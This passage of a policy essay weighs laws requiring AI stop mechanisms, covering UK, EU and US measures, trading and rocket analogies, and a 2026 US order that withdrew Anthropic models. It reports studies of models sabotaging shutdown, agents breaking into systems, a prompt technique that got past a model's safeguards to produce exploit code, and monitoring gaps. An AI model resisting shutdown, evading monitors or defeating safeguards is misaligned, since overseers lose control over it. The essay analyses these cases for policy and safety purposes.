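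Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the proposal there with Baroness Kidron. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to August 21. It would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. The amendment itself would not have created these powers, so a government that did not want them could have chosen not to make the regulations.

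To issue an order, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

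The text requires a compromise to have happened already, although supporters described a more preventive power. A minister could have stopped an attack from spreading from one hospital to the rest of the health service, but could not have closed a laboratory merely because its next model looked dangerous. Clement-Jones wanted to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, thought the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Superintelligence appears only in a separate duty to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies.

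The clause was stronger on preparation. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, give the government a secure way to contact them, and rehearse emergencies regularly. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Sobel's version placed these duties only on data-centre operators, but Clement-Jones and Kidron extended them to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, with up to two years in prison for failing to comply. Because the duties covered data centres used for training, an order to close one would have stopped any training run inside it.

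Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have had to explain it to Parliament and take steps to arrange a debate. The courts' role was less clear. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but under the text the government would give notice of action it had already taken. The right to apply to the court covered direct enforcement by the government, such as closing premises or turning off systems itself, but not the original order. A company that obeyed an order would presumably have had to seek ordinary judicial review to challenge it. In the enforcement cases, the High Court could have awarded compensation, which might have made ministers more careful.

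Kidron also proposed "red lines" for AI services that fall under the cyber-security rules. Before offering such a service in Britain, a company would have had to show, among other things, that the service was not capable of evading shutdown, and get approval from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced models. This would be harder to satisfy than a duty to build an off switch, which a company can quickly show to be working, because a model that never evades shutdown during tests may still be capable of doing so.

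### Why the British government refused

The British government rejected the emergency power on September 11, 2026. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). The spokesperson also said that companies are responsible for the safety of their products and that the bill already strengthens protection of essential services and data centres. Officials were still considering more targeted measures.

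The argument about other countries is sound for systems that run abroad. If agents on American servers attacked a British hospital, closing every data centre in Britain would not stop them and would cause far more damage than the attack. Britain also depends on American and Chinese models and has no general-purpose AI developer of its own (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

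But the amendment would also have let a minister shut down computers in Britain, wherever their users were. Miotti had already argued in May that Britain is not truly sovereign if it "can't pull the plug when AI national security threats happen on its soil". Clement-Jones likewise argued that the government lacks a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government's statement addresses neither point, so although it gives good reason to expect little from a British switch in a foreign attack, it is a weak argument against having one for machines in Britain.

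Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the power but says that it "only solves half the problem". He argues that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies already gives other countries, in effect, a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells a domestic alternative, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that an American order can interrupt services elsewhere. Also in June, the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

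### What ministers proposed instead

The government has since proposed a power to direct suppliers' customers. Under its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the Secretary of State could direct an operator of an essential service to stop using, remove or disable goods or services from a supplier, including a foreign one. The Secretary of State would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate in view of a risk to national security.

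The amendments do not mention AI when describing this power, but "services" is broad enough to include a hosted model. A minister could therefore tell an electricity company to disconnect from a model whose developer is in California. This partly answers the government's objection that Britain cannot turn AI off, although the model would keep running for everyone else. The power is not designed for emergencies lasting minutes. Parliament would first have to approve regulations naming the organisations it applies to, with a faster procedure for urgent cases, and each direction must allow a reasonable time to comply.

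On October 19 the government tabled another amendment, this one specifically about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith reads it as much broader, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. She objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that more regulation could delay British access to new models. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures suggest that regulation does delay or prevent releases, though they do not measure how much a stop power would add to that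 effect.

Clement-Jones had tabled a further clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute. He and the government now agree that the state should be able to examine AI companies, but they still disagree on whether it should be able to shut down their systems.

### The European Union's stop button

The European Parliament endorsed kill switches in February 2017, in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. A model "licence" for designers, included in an annex, advised them to build in obvious opt-out mechanisms ("kill switches") as far as was consistent with reasonable design objectives. The annex also recommended that robots be able to undo their last action or series of actions. Unlike a stop, an undo function might cancel the furniture retailer's two orders. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation but did not bind designers.

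Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters because some machines, such as a surgical robot in the middle of an operation, are dangerous if they stop suddenly. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details.

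The Act classes systems as "high-risk" based on their use, not their capability. The category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. A simple program that ranks job applicants will usually need a stop procedure, while a far more capable research model may not. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. It would probably not have required a stop button for the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

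These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the law to postpone them. The stop-button requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, a company that uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it presents a risk must suspend it and inform the authorities. National regulators can order a provider to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

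Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. They do not specify a stop button, but the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has had these powers since August 2026. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

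The Commission's power is the closest thing to a stop order in force in any of the three places, but it comes from product regulation and doesn't work like an emergency switch. The Commission may evaluate the model and talk with the provider before it demands any action. A withdrawal applies to the European market, so the provider could keep running the model for American customers or use it internally to train a successor. A demand to reduce risk might affect how a company trains its next model, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run.

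### The measures compared

The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act for comparison.

| Measure | Who must build what | Who may order a stop | Does it cover training? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models and operators of large computing clusters: the ability to shut down promptly | A court, at the attorney general's request | Yes | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
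| California, SB 53 | Nobody has to build a stop mechanism; developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Nobody | No stop duty | Law since 2025 |
| California, 2026 report | Developers of large models: shutdown protocols that work in a demonstration | State officials, with court review afterwards | Testing during training and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement | Recommendation only |
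| Britain, Clement-Jones amendment | Data-centre operators and large AI providers: shutdown equipment, secure channels and regular exercises | Secretary of State, once regulations exist | Yes, by closing the data centre | Government rejected it in September 2026 |
| Britain, directions about suppliers | Nobody; essential services must disconnect a supplier when told to | Secretary of State | No | Government amendment, 2026 |
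| EU, 2017 resolution | Robot designers: obvious kill switches | Nobody | No | Advice only |
| EU, AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: a stop button or similar procedure | The user's own staff; national regulators can order withdrawal or recall | No | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, AI Act, general-purpose models | No specific stop mechanism | European Commission, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Not expressly | Law; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
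| United States, AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial providers: the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut down | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not expressly | Bill in committee |

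## Should the law require developers to build a stop mechanism?

Perez examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding rules on stopping AI in only seven. Legislators could add a rule that requires companies to maintain and test a working stop mechanism but lets each company, rather than officials, decide when to use it.

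### Who pays when nobody can stop a system?

A developer pays the whole cost of a stop mechanism, but much of the benefit goes to other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company had to detect the intrusion and clean up after it.

This can lead a developer to spend too little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a mechanism costs $50 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. It saves society an average of $100 million a year (0.001 × $100 billion), twice its cost. But a developer with $30 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the mechanism saves the developer an average of only $30 million a year (0.001 × $30 billion). Because this is less than the mechanism costs, the developer does better financially by leaving it out.

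Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this problem in environmental accidents. Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, but a law could require it. They would then pay premiums every year for the risk of a disaster whose damages they could not cover themselves, and an insurer might offer a discount for a tested stop mechanism. To set the premium, though, the insurer would have to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

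Making developers liable for accidents is another alternative, but its effect is uncertain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and another that builds a product on it. Extra liability for the provider gives both companies a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. Either effect can outweigh the other. The provider may also pass the cost on through higher access fees.

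Developers already have good reasons to guard against smaller accidents. They want to keep their customers, and some customers now ask for something like a kill switch in their contracts, according to Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. But such a clause protects only the customer who negotiated it, not a bystander whose computers the agent attacks.

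### Can voluntary promises do the job?

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises that become expensive. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge covered developing new models, not switching off a running one, but competition puts the same pressure on both. A company that delays a product to test its stop mechanism may lose business to one that doesn't. A legal duty removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against foreign rivals it doesn't cover.

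The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Perez found that none of the leading developers' own safety frameworks commits the company to making its systems interruptible or provides for halting a model that is already running.

Voluntary action has still produced some results. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring, though no law required it to. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios. But OpenAI made the change only after the breach, and could reverse it.

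### What would a duty add to existing controls?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off. Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in June 2026, and Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. If every large developer can do this, a legal duty to build a stop mechanism might only produce paperwork.

But selective control is harder, as that withdrawal showed. A legal duty would add the most where developers lack selective control, for example over the credentials of their customers' agents or the jobs their unreleased models have started. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions neither.

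Perez's study of past incidents suggests that people lack the legal authority to stop an AI system more often than they lack the technology. He had two language models classify 1,213 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and settled many of the disputed cases himself. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

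A duty to build stop mechanisms would therefore have done little about most of the recorded harm, much of which came from deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring. The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own. In 30 of the 35 such incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing. This is only weak support for a duty covering agents, because just six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while most involved vehicles or robots, and Perez warns that the classification of autonomy was the least reliable part of his data.

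### Would attackers use the switch?

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. Like Nvidia, it compares the switch to the flawed Clipper chip. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, only one commercial phone ever used that chip.

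CyberScoop's article concedes that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch puts a service's availability at risk. The Clipper chip also gave officials their own means of access. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would instead send an order for the company's staff to carry out, so the government would hold no key that could be stolen.

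Attackers target safety equipment, however. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. AI agents can also shut down too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

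These cases show that a stop mechanism needs protection, not that developers are safer without one. When a developer hosts its own model, its administrators can already shut down the service, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts. A legal duty would increase the danger if it led a company to combine separate controls into a single switch. Legislators could guard against this by requiring the company to verify every command and have two people approve a full shutdown. If the mechanism pauses the model rather than erasing it, the company can reverse the outage caused by a successful attack.

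An outage could still be serious, because banks, power grids and water systems are starting to depend on AI agents, as CyberScoop's article points out. But ordinary faults can also take down a hosted model, so these customers need a backup whether or not the law requires a kill switch.

### Would a switch create false confidence?

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out the people in charge by changing the passwords on its own servers. It argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem and that regulation should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. A switch behind those passwords would be useless, so developers have reason to put the stop mechanism where the system cannot reach it, as Perez recommends, and a law could require them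 to do so.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, objects that a large organisation runs thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down would do more damage than one faulty agent. The article cites more than 2,000 malicious packages that appeared in May 2026 on RubyGems, a public software library, and that researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI agents. It argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the incident. It says companies should instead know which credentials and networks an agent can reach, and be able to revoke its access to one system without disturbing the rest.

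This is good advice, but revoking an agent's credentials is also a way of stopping it. The article's main objection is to a single switch for everything. A stop could also be useful even if it came too late to prevent the first malicious upload, because it could prevent many of the later ones. Limiting an agent's access in advance serves a different purpose from being able to stop it. Perez notes that the usual security advice, to give agents as few permissions as possible and have a person approve important actions, does not halt a system that is already running.

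False confidence is a more serious danger in detection. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. A developer with monitoring like this could have an excellent stop mechanism and not know when to use it. A law that required the mechanism but not monitoring would encourage the complacency its critics fear.

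People also fail to use switches that are in plain sight. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that a legal duty to build a stop mechanism should include practice for the staff who would have to use it.

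### Outdated rules and compliance costs

A rule that specifies a technique can become outdated when the technology changes. CyberScoop reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that works on AI testing, has not finished its security standards for agents. If Congress required a particular design now, it might soon have to change the law.

Legislators can avoid much of this problem by specifying a result. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, requires a company to be able to stop inference but doesn't specify how. But the Act's list of results reflects how companies sell AI today, through accounts on hosted services. A broader rule might require a developer to be able to stop everything its system has started on machines and accounts the developer controls. That rule would take longer to become outdated, but regulators would find compliance harder to check.

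Bhargava expects some opposition to the bill because the mechanism is "costly and burdensome" to build and existing systems may lack it. This seems to conflict with the claim that developers can already switch their models off, but both can be true if selective control costs much more to build than a full shutdown.

A fixed cost also weighs more on small companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.1% at one earning $10 billion. The bill's $500 million revenue threshold protects smaller developers from this burden. But small companies have the fewest assets to lose, so the argument from unpaid harm applies most strongly to them. A start-up with an advanced model and few sales could cause as much damage as an established rival, yet the bill would exempt it. Legislators could require a working mechanism from all developers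 of the most capable models, and outside audits only from larger companies.

### Trading: a rule that did not save Knight Capital

Financial regulators have required emergency controls on automated trading for more than a decade. The US market-access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits, though it doesn't mention a kill switch. Brokers must review these controls every year.

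Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, was subject to this rule when it installed new software in the summer of 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order, a technician copied the software to seven servers but missed an eighth, which still contained old code. On the morning of August 1, customer orders reactivated that code. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

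The firm had received 97 internal e-mails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses grow faster. Knight had no adequate procedures for such an emergency, and its financial limits were not connected to anything that would block the orders. The Commission fined it $12 million for breaking the rule.

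The European Union's rule, in force since 2018, is more explicit. A trading firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the function, and the firm must test each year that its controls still work under heavy trading.

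Even this rule does not prevent every accident. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and in May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business mistakenly created a sell order for $444 billion instead of $58 million. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An algorithm began selling the rest and had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, criticising its slow response to internal alerts and its lack of a control that would have rejected the whole order.

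Knight's loss supports a duty to test and rehearse, because the law already required controls and Knight's did not work. Citigroup's error shows that cancelling pending orders can limit a loss even when it comes late. AI developers have a harder task than either firm. Every share order carries a label that identifies its sender and goes through a known market, which can also block it. An AI agent may act through dozens of unrelated services, and many of them cannot identify the agent that sent a request.

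### Rockets: how reliable is reliable enough?

Rocket regulations set a minimum reliability for stop mechanisms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires a highly reliable flight safety system if a plausible failure would cause an average of more than 0.01 casualties outside the controlled area. The system must be able to end the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or shutting off its engines. Engineers must be 95% confident that the system, as designed, would fail no more than once in a thousand uses.

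Testing alone could hardly establish this for a rocket. If a system works with probability r, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is r<sup>n</sup>. To show a reliability of at least r with 95% confidence, a developer must run enough tests without a failure that r<sup>n</sup> is at most 0.05. For r = 0.999, that takes 2,995 consecutive successful tests. Launch companies therefore rely on duplicated parts, component tests and engineering analysis.

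An AI developer could rehearse far more often, because stopping a test copy of a model destroys nothing. The table applies the same formula to shutdown drills.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Drills needed, with no failures | Time at one drill a week | Time at one drill an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 7 months | 29 hours |
| 0.99 | 299 | 5.7 years | 12 days |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 57 years | 125 days |

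Automated drills could therefore support a demanding legal standard for the simpler layers of a stop mechanism, such as revoking credentials or ending inference. Full rehearsals with staff at several sites would probably happen a few times a year at most, which is too few to demonstrate reliability as high as 0.999.

Such requirements do not guarantee that a stop mechanism will work properly. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the safety system detonated its explosives, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later. SpaceX strengthened and retested the system, which destroyed the upper stage on the second flight, in November. False stops also happen. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing its data signal. The company later found that the rocket had been working properly and that a contractor had set up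 some ground equipment incorrectly.

By the end of 2024, no licensed commercial launch in the United States had killed a member of the public. Flight termination is part of the reason, but so are coastal launch sites and the rule that companies need a licence before they fly. The FAA's experience is also relevant to the worry about outdated rules. In 2021 it began replacing detailed design requirements with rules that mostly state the result a launch company must achieve, and it kept the 0.999 figure.

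A rocket is easier to stop safely than a widely used AI system, because destroying a rocket over the ocean harms almost nobody, while shutting down a model may disrupt a hospital that uses it. A chemical plant is a closer comparison. Stopping one abruptly can release the gases that its operators want to contain, so, as Perez explains, regulations require trained staff to shut the plant down in a safe order. A legal duty for AI developers to build a stop mechanism would similarly have to cover how a service stops, including what happens to customers who depend on it.

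### Phones: did the switch reduce theft?

Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that kill switches are a normal part of powerful machines, and gives the example of the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely after a theft. In 2014, California made such switches compulsory for smartphones manufactured from July 2015 and sold in the state. An owner had to be able to make a stolen phone unusable, and the lock had to survive a factory reset. The phone also had to offer to turn the feature on during setup, though owners could decline.

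In February 2015 prosecutors credited the technology with cutting iPhone thefts by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock. But Apple had done this in September 2013, almost two years before California's requirement took effect, so although the lock may have reduced theft, these figures can't be used as evidence that the law did.

Even the lock's effect is open to dispute, because Apple introduced it everywhere at once, leaving no similar cities without it to compare. We can still roughly compare brands. In New York, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no similar lock yet, rose by more than 40%. Thieves may have switched brands. If so, Apple's lock partly shifted theft to other phones, which is an argument for a rule that covers every manufacturer.

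The phone industry preferred voluntary action. In April 2014, before California passed its law, the main manufacturers and networks promised to offer free anti-theft tools by July 2015. The law went further by making each phone prompt its owner to use them. CTIA, the industry's trade association, had also warned that hackers could use a kill switch to disable phones, including those of the police and the military. No attack on that scale has become public, but smaller ones had already happened. In 2012, hackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In 2014, attackers used stolen passwords to lock Australian users' iPhones and demanded money. The 2014 attackers didn't need a flaw in the lock, which suggests that an AI developer should protect the accounts that can issue a stop command at least as carefully as the stop mechanism.

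The phone lock makes a stolen phone less valuable, whereas an AI stop mechanism is meant to correct a system that is behaving dangerously. Thieves adapted to the lock by tricking owners into revealing their passwords, selling phones for parts and shipping them abroad, and by 2024 phone theft in London was rising sharply again. An AI stop mechanism that works in its first year may also need regular changes to keep working.

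### Testing a mechanism against resistance

In all three industries, the stop mechanism is threatened only by faults or by people. Trading software, rockets and phones have no reason to prevent a stop, and Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. A capable AI agent may have a reason to prevent a stop, because staying on helps it finish its task.

Laboratory tests show that AI systems can resist shutdown, but not that they often do so in ordinary use. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a separate test built from realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases. Perez found only two examples of resistance among his 1,213 real incidents: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot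 that kept returning to a political topic after its operators tried to correct it. Neither clearly shows a system trying to keep itself running.

Even a small chance that a model will resist being stopped limits what a test can prove. The drill arithmetic holds only if a real emergency resembles the drills, and a model that recognised a drill could stop correctly 2,995 times and then resist in a real emergency. Firmer instructions may not help. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models were more likely to resist when the command to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions instead of the user's message.

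The law should therefore require that controls outside the model, such as credentials and server access, be tested by someone trying to defeat them. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in this way and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. Requiring a stop mechanism without such tests would add little for companies that can already switch off the models they host. A requirement that includes the tests is worth imposing on developers of the most capable systems even if models rarely resist being stopped, because attackers can exploit the same weaknesses and careless software updates can trigger them.

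## Who should be able to order a stop, and on what evidence?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, one of which was already on sale to the public. Congress had never passed a law for ordering such withdrawals. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict what goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The models were offline for 18 days.

### The order of June 12

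Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

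At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably check nationality, it cut off every customer's access to both models but kept its older models available.

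The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a single company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain its product. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

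Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled technology and to treat remote access to one as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

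On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

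### What each side said

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. In his account, the technique gave users something close to a working cyberweapon, and the order was a last resort, issued reluctantly.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up minor, already known flaws. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Outsiders could check this specific claim, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The claim also concerns only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried more about what else users could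 get from the model after finding one way past its safeguards.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI researchers have since tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

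### A power without a standard

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible legal basis but no standard for using it. He distinguishes three things the order might have controlled. The first is the model's weights, which export law covers most clearly. But customers never receive the weights, so a ban on exporting them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might be needed to fix the problem. The second is dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack, which the law arguably also covers. The third is all foreign access. A ban on that is the hardest to justify, because it makes sense only if the company's safeguards don't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. He concludes that Congress should set standards and a defined process if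 the government is going to switch models on and off.

Anthropic had asked for something similar. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found it unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, and who could restore access and by what criteria. A law on stop orders could require officials to answer most of these questions in the order itself. Kessler testified that letters imposing such orders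 do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The gaps remained in October, after more incidents and several bills. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

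Simple arithmetic can help with the question of when. Let p be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, H the size of that harm, e the share of it that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of the interruption. Without a stop, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it is C plus the harm that the stop fails to prevent, p × (1 − e) × H. A stop is therefore worth ordering when

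p × e × H > C

Suppose that H is $10 billion and C is $300 million. The threshold for p is 3% if the stop would prevent all the harm (e = 1), and 6% if it would prevent half. These figures are invented, and H would have to include deaths and injuries as well as money.

A threshold of 3% is far below the usual civil court standard, that a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who required the harm itself to be more likely than not would refuse many stops worth ordering. A law should therefore set one standard for how likely the harm must be and another for how good the evidence for that estimate must be. Officials could, for example, have compelling evidence that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening.

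A low threshold also means many stops will look foolish afterwards. If officials ordered 100 stops, each at exactly a 3% chance of disaster, about 97 would prove unnecessary. The stops would cost $30 billion and prevent three disasters that would have cost $30 billion in total. Companies and voters would see the 97 interruptions but not the three prevented disasters, and might well turn against the power to order stops.

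The cost of a stop also rises with its length. If an interruption costs $100 million a day, extending it from three days to 18 raises the total from $300 million to $1.8 billion and the threshold from 3% to 18%. Evidence that justifies a three-day stop may not justify a longer one, so an order should expire after a few days unless officials renew it with better evidence.

Even when a full shutdown passes the test, a narrower measure may be better. If p is 5%, a full shutdown that prevents 90% of the harm has an expected benefit of $450 million and costs $300 million, for a net gain of $150 million. Blocking one dangerous ability might prevent only 60% of the harm but cost $30 million, for a net gain of $270 million. The full shutdown is better only when p exceeds 9%.

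Much of the dispute in June was about e. If attackers could do the same work with another model, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little. If e is 0.05, the threshold in the example rises to 60%, and if e is below 0.03, no probability is high enough. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks the order gained some time but did not improve safety. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview completed it in three. He acknowledges that such evidence does not prove other models have caught up. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and neither result measures Mythos 5.

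Krikorian's other argument concerns C, the harm a stop does. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs that they fixed in a single release. When defenders lose a tool like this, the flaws they would have fixed stay open to attackers, so a stop causes some extra danger as well as lost business.

### Who could know the numbers in time?

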